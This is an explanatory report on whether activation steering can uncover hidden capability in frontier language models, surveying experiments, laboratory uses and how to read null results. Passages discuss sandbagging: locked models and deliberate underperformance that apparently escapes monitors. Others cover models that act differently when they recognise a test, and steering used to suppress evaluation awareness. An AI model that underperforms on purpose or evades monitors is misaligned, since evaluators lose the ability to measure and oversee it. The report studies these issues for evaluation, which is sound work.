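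In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single demonstration also helped models without a lock. It raised the score of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. A model that the team had trained to have harmless quirks also gained 10 points, on difficult science questions. These results suggest that ordinary tuned models have some room to improve too, though far less than the locked ones. The gains are probably slightly inflated, because the auditors trained for many rounds and kept the one with the largest improvement on the test.

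## What the evidence implies for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, are much larger than most models in the paired tests and have had far more post-training, especially reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, says the training data included text generated by other models, so training may also have involved some distillation. Developers rarely publish the proportions of reinforcement learning and distillation they use.

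The paired results most favourable to steering tuned models are weaker evidence for frontier models. Instruction tuning had raised Alpaca's truthfulness score by only 2 points before steering added 33. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 14 points on mathematics from vectors trained by reinforcement learning, but a frontier model has probably already had a lot of that kind of training.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from repeating that training with a vector. Adding the same vector at every token adds a constant term to a layer, and training all the weights can produce nearly the same change. If reinforcement learning continued until no small change to the weights raised the reward, no small fixed vector would raise it either, at least on the same tasks. Real training stops before that point and has several goals. A developer who rewards correct answers, short answers and refusals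 of dangerous requests gets a compromise between them, so a vector aimed only at correct answers might still improve accuracy.

Attempts to rebuild reasoning models from their base models are also a weaker guide to frontier models, because the results differed greatly between models trained with reinforcement learning and those trained by distillation, and a frontier model may have had both.

### Steering during training and at run time

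Some of the closest direct evidence comes from Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. They further fine-tuned small open models, including Qwen3-4B, and tested whether a steering vector was more useful during this training or afterwards. They computed the vector by averaging, over the training questions, the difference between the model's activations on its own answer and on a reference answer.

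One version of each model was trained with steering and tested without it. Another was trained normally and steered only during the test. The last two rows use a stronger model's answers as the reference, so they involve distillation.

| Model and test | Normal fine-tuning | Steering during training only | Steering during the test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 59.1% | 64.1% | 44.4% |
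| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 24.6% | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.9% | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 80.1% | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B distilled from Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.8% | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B distilled from Qwen3-8B, MATH | 21.2% | 31.2% | 10.8% |

Steering during the test lowered all six scores, by 2.3 to 14.7 points, while steering during training raised all six, by 1.7 to 10.0 points. For the first four rows, the team trained with a separate vector for each question, so the results in the last two columns don't come from exactly the same vector. But training with the average vector also raised those four scores, though by less. The team did not steer Google's Gemma 4, which only supplied reference answers.

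Their explanation is that the vector mostly carries the style and format of the reference answers. When steering supplies these during training, the weights can learn the part that matters for correctness. As evidence, they found that training with steering changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector. If the explanation is right, adding the vector again after training would only disturb the model.

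These results are weak evidence about headroom, because the vector pointed towards reference answers and not specifically towards correct ones. On a coding test, it pointed partly away from the direction that separated passing programs from failing ones (a cosine similarity of about −0.45). Chen, Vyas and colleagues do not claim that it was a good vector for run-time steering. The experiment does show that a vector can help a model learn and still make the finished model worse.

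In the same study, a vector computed by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on correct ones let the model learn during reinforcement learning even from problems on which every attempt failed. The team ranked the failed attempts by how far their activations pointed in the "correct" direction and gave the higher-ranked ones a small reward. Llama-3.2-3B, trained this way on grade-school problems, scored 32.0% on the harder MATH-500, compared with 26.6% after normal reinforcement learning. If frontier developers train with such vectors, an evaluator who later extracts a similar one may improve the model less by steering with it.

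*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports the opposite result at run time. Its method, ASH, produces a trained model and a steering vector fitted on mathematics. Using that vector with the trained model raised scores on logic questions and coding problems, neither of which the vector was fitted on:

| Model trained with ASH | Points gained on LogiQA | Points gained on LiveCodeBench |
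|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The scores count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so the vector may have made the attempts more varied rather than individually more accurate. Even so, training doesn't always eliminate the gain from a vector. These models are small, and two of them were base models before the training, so their gains are weak evidence of how large any gain on a frontier model would be.

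### Better answers and shorter reasoning

Much of the research on steering reasoning models is about shortening their reasoning. Shorter reasoning saves time and money, but it counts as a gain in capability only if the model also solves more problems.

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) paired a model's own long solutions to 50 problems with terse solutions from GPT-4o, and extracted a steering vector from the difference. On grade-school problems, steering shortened the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 67% and raised its accuracy by 0.2 points. On MATH-500, it shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 51% and raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, equivalent to two of the 500 questions. Some of the longest unsteered answers had exceeded the token limit or kept switching between approaches, so even this small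 gain may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a similar idea on Qwen3 reasoning models with up to 235 billion parameters, much closer to frontier size than the models in the paired tests. The method has four steps:

1. Take one correct solution and find the 35 paragraph breaks after which the model begins to doubt itself, with words such as "Wait" or "But".
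2. Use a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turn activations into text and text back into activations, to describe the model's state at each break. Then edit the description so that it predicts the next step of the solution instead of a doubt.
3. Convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and average the differences into one direction.
4. Add this direction at paragraph breaks while the model reasons about new problems.

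For the larger models, Vitenko translated the direction with a fitted linear map and tuned its strength separately. The table shows the results on 400 questions from MATH and 128 harder competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy change | Competition: accuracy without steering | Competition: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30% | −2.1 points | 50.0% | −7.0 points |
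| 8B | 32% | −0.1 points | 72.7% | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 30% | −0.6 points | 76.6% | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 35% | −0.8 points | 83.4% | −5.6 points |

Steering removed about 91% of the largest model's paragraphs of doubt on the MATH questions, which suggests that steering need not lose its effect as models grow. That figure may overstate the change because the count covers only English words, and at full steering strength the smallest model wrote partly in Chinese on 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

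None of these models became more accurate. In a separate test of the smallest model on all of MATH-500, the accuracy loss grew from zero on the easiest problems to 8.2 points on the hardest. This is probably because hard problems need more of the checks that steering removes, although Vitenko could not separate this from other side effects. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) instead steers towards steps that make progress on the problem, aiming to find more correct solutions.

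On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of the smallest model's tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Someone with a fixed token budget could then make about 1.8 attempts at each problem instead of one, which helps if a program can pick out the right answer. On the competition problems, VERS saved only 14% of the same model's tokens, so the extra attempts would probably not make up for the lost accuracy.

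On the 322 GSM8K questions that the model didn't already solve reliably, a system prompt asking for concise solutions raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same. The model therefore had some room to improve on these harder questions, but the vector didn't produce that improvement.

### What laboratories have used steering for

Outside researchers usually can't steer a closed frontier model because they don't have its weights, so the public evidence comes mostly from developers. Anthropic's published uses of steering mainly concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed this awareness in scenarios staged to tempt the model and in longer simulated conversations. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model had become more aware of tests during post-training, and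 Anthropic steered it along the features that had become more active.

In similar experiments on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, steering increased its cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card. When Anthropic steered Claude Mythos 5 to suppress its awareness of graders, the model communicated differently in coding tasks, according to its system card.

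Steering experiments need careful controls. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5. A summary by gentic.news reports that vectors from unrelated contrasts also shifted the model's behaviour, and that stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. If this is right, a change in behaviour after steering against evaluation awareness doesn't prove that the awareness caused the original behaviour. Similarly, a higher capability score after steering wouldn't prove that the concept the vector was meant to represent caused the gain.

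Anthropic also planned to use steering to make a model less useful. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the original Fable 5 system card listed steering vectors among the methods for limiting help with frontier model development without telling the user. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, after strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model. The plan suggests that Anthropic expected steering to affect what a frontier model can do. But making a model worse is much easier than making it better, since almost any large disturbance will degrade it.

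None of these uses was an attempt to raise a capability score, and there appears to be no published case of a laboratory raising one by steering a frontier model. The likely gain is therefore unknown, and the lack of published gains doesn't show that laboratories have tried and failed.

Laboratories also check for hidden ability without using steering. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that a grader model reviewed 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, 500 of them from a version without safeguards, and found almost no sign of deliberate underperformance. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, seems able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. The absence of visible underperformance in transcripts is therefore fairly weak evidence that a frontier model is showing its full ability.

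### What to expect from each cause of a low score

The likely gain depends on why the model scored badly. The expectations in this table are inferences from the experiments on smaller models.

| Cause | Example | Expected gain from steering a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing format or weak prompting | The answer is right but the grader can't find it | Little |
| Unreliable use of a skill | The model solves the problem in six attempts out of ten | Modest |
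| Suppressed ability | The model refuses or deliberately answers wrongly | Possibly large |
| Missing knowledge | The question is about something absent from the training data | None |

Post-training already teaches a model to answer in the expected form, so the large gains that base models got from steering towards the right format should mostly disappear. A poor evaluation set-up can still lower a frontier model's score, for example if the evaluator allows too few tokens or gives poor instructions for using a tool. Correcting the set-up takes less work than steering and is more likely to succeed.

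When a model performs a skill unreliably, a steering vector improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes a method that steers only when a classifier predicts failure from the model's early activations. On competition problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83, meaning it would rank a random failure as riskier than a random success 83% of the time. Steering selectively should protect many answers that would have been right anyway, but training the classifier requires problems with known outcomes.

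Even a modest improvement could matter on long tasks. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right 99% of the time. It would complete the task about 37% of the time. If steering raised the success rate per step to 99.5%, the completion rate would rise to 61%, and if steering lowered it to 98.5%, the completion rate would fall to 22%. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. Still, short test questions may not show whether steering helps or harms an agent.

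Fine-tuning may produce many of the same gains as steering. In the syllogism experiments by Maraia and colleagues, fine-tuning did about as well as steering for Qwen and Gemma models, within roughly 7% either way, but steering did better for Mistral-7B. A lab that can steer its own model can usually fine-tune it too, so a gain from steering is most informative when fine-tuning has not already produced it.

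Suppression is the cause most likely to leave a large gain for steering. Reference grafting recovered nearly all of the hidden performance of many locked models, and safety training deliberately suppresses abilities when it teaches a model to refuse. Laboratories already correct for much of this in their tests. Anthropic runs some biological tests on a version trained without safeguards. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound on dual-use capability, which has both useful and harmful applications. After either correction, steering against refusal should add little. OpenAI's correction would miss deliberate underperformance that looks like real failure, and such underperformance could also remain in a version trained without safeguards.

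An extracted vector can't supply a fact missing from the model. Claude Mythos 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so steering with an extracted vector can't give it the result of an election held that August. A vector trained on the answers could add some of them, but that would be teaching the model new facts rather than drawing out information it already contains.

Steering can still raise a knowledge score by making a model more willing to guess. On a test of factual knowledge, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so that its score for right answers minus wrong ones was slightly lower. If steering caused the same change, an evaluator who counted only right answers could wrongly conclude that it had uncovered hidden knowledge.

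### How to read a null result

If a steering vector doesn't raise a frontier model's score, the model may still have room to improve that the vector didn't exploit, as with VERS on the harder GSM8K questions. Evaluators should report corrections and new errors separately, because they can cancel out in the overall score.

A small test can miss a gain from steering. With 100 questions and a success rate of 50%, the score has a standard error of 5 points from chance. Comparing the same questions with and without steering reduces this uncertainty, but a gain of 2 or 3 points would still be easy to miss. The search for a good vector may also be too short. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and mostly watched its behaviour. Searching many layers, strengths and vectors in that time would be hard, even with full access to the weights.

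A null result is more reassuring if the method would usually have found a hidden ability. Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of having one. A null result lowers that chance to about 1% if the method would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, but only to about 7% if it would do so three times out of ten. The true success rate for frontier models is unknown.

Evaluators can estimate how well a method recovers hidden abilities by training a copy of the model to hide an ability they have already measured, then trying to recover it. If the method fails on the copy, its failure on the original is almost no evidence that the original has nothing hidden. If it succeeds on the copy, failure on the original is stronger evidence, but only about abilities hidden in a similar way. Grafting failed when its examples came from an ability hidden in a different way, and neither steering nor fine-tuning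 recovered abilities hidden by circuit-breaking. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, the AI Security Institute tried ten detection methods with mixed success.

Steering a model to act as if it isn't being tested may help too. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Steering made it behave during tests as it would in normal use, even with a vector taken from the model before that training. An evaluator could combine such a vector with one meant to improve performance, in case the model is holding back because it recognises the test. The experiment measured a coding habit, so it doesn't show that such steering would uncover a hidden skill.

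Steering gains on base models come partly from answer format, so they can't replace tests on the frontier model itself. Qwen3-235B already scored 99.2% on the MATH questions used for VERS, so no method could have added more than 0.8 points. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but the base model's gain doesn't show how much a vector could raise the frontier model's score on them. Tests on base models can also understate the effect of steering, since the direction for backtracking had no visible effect until after post-training.
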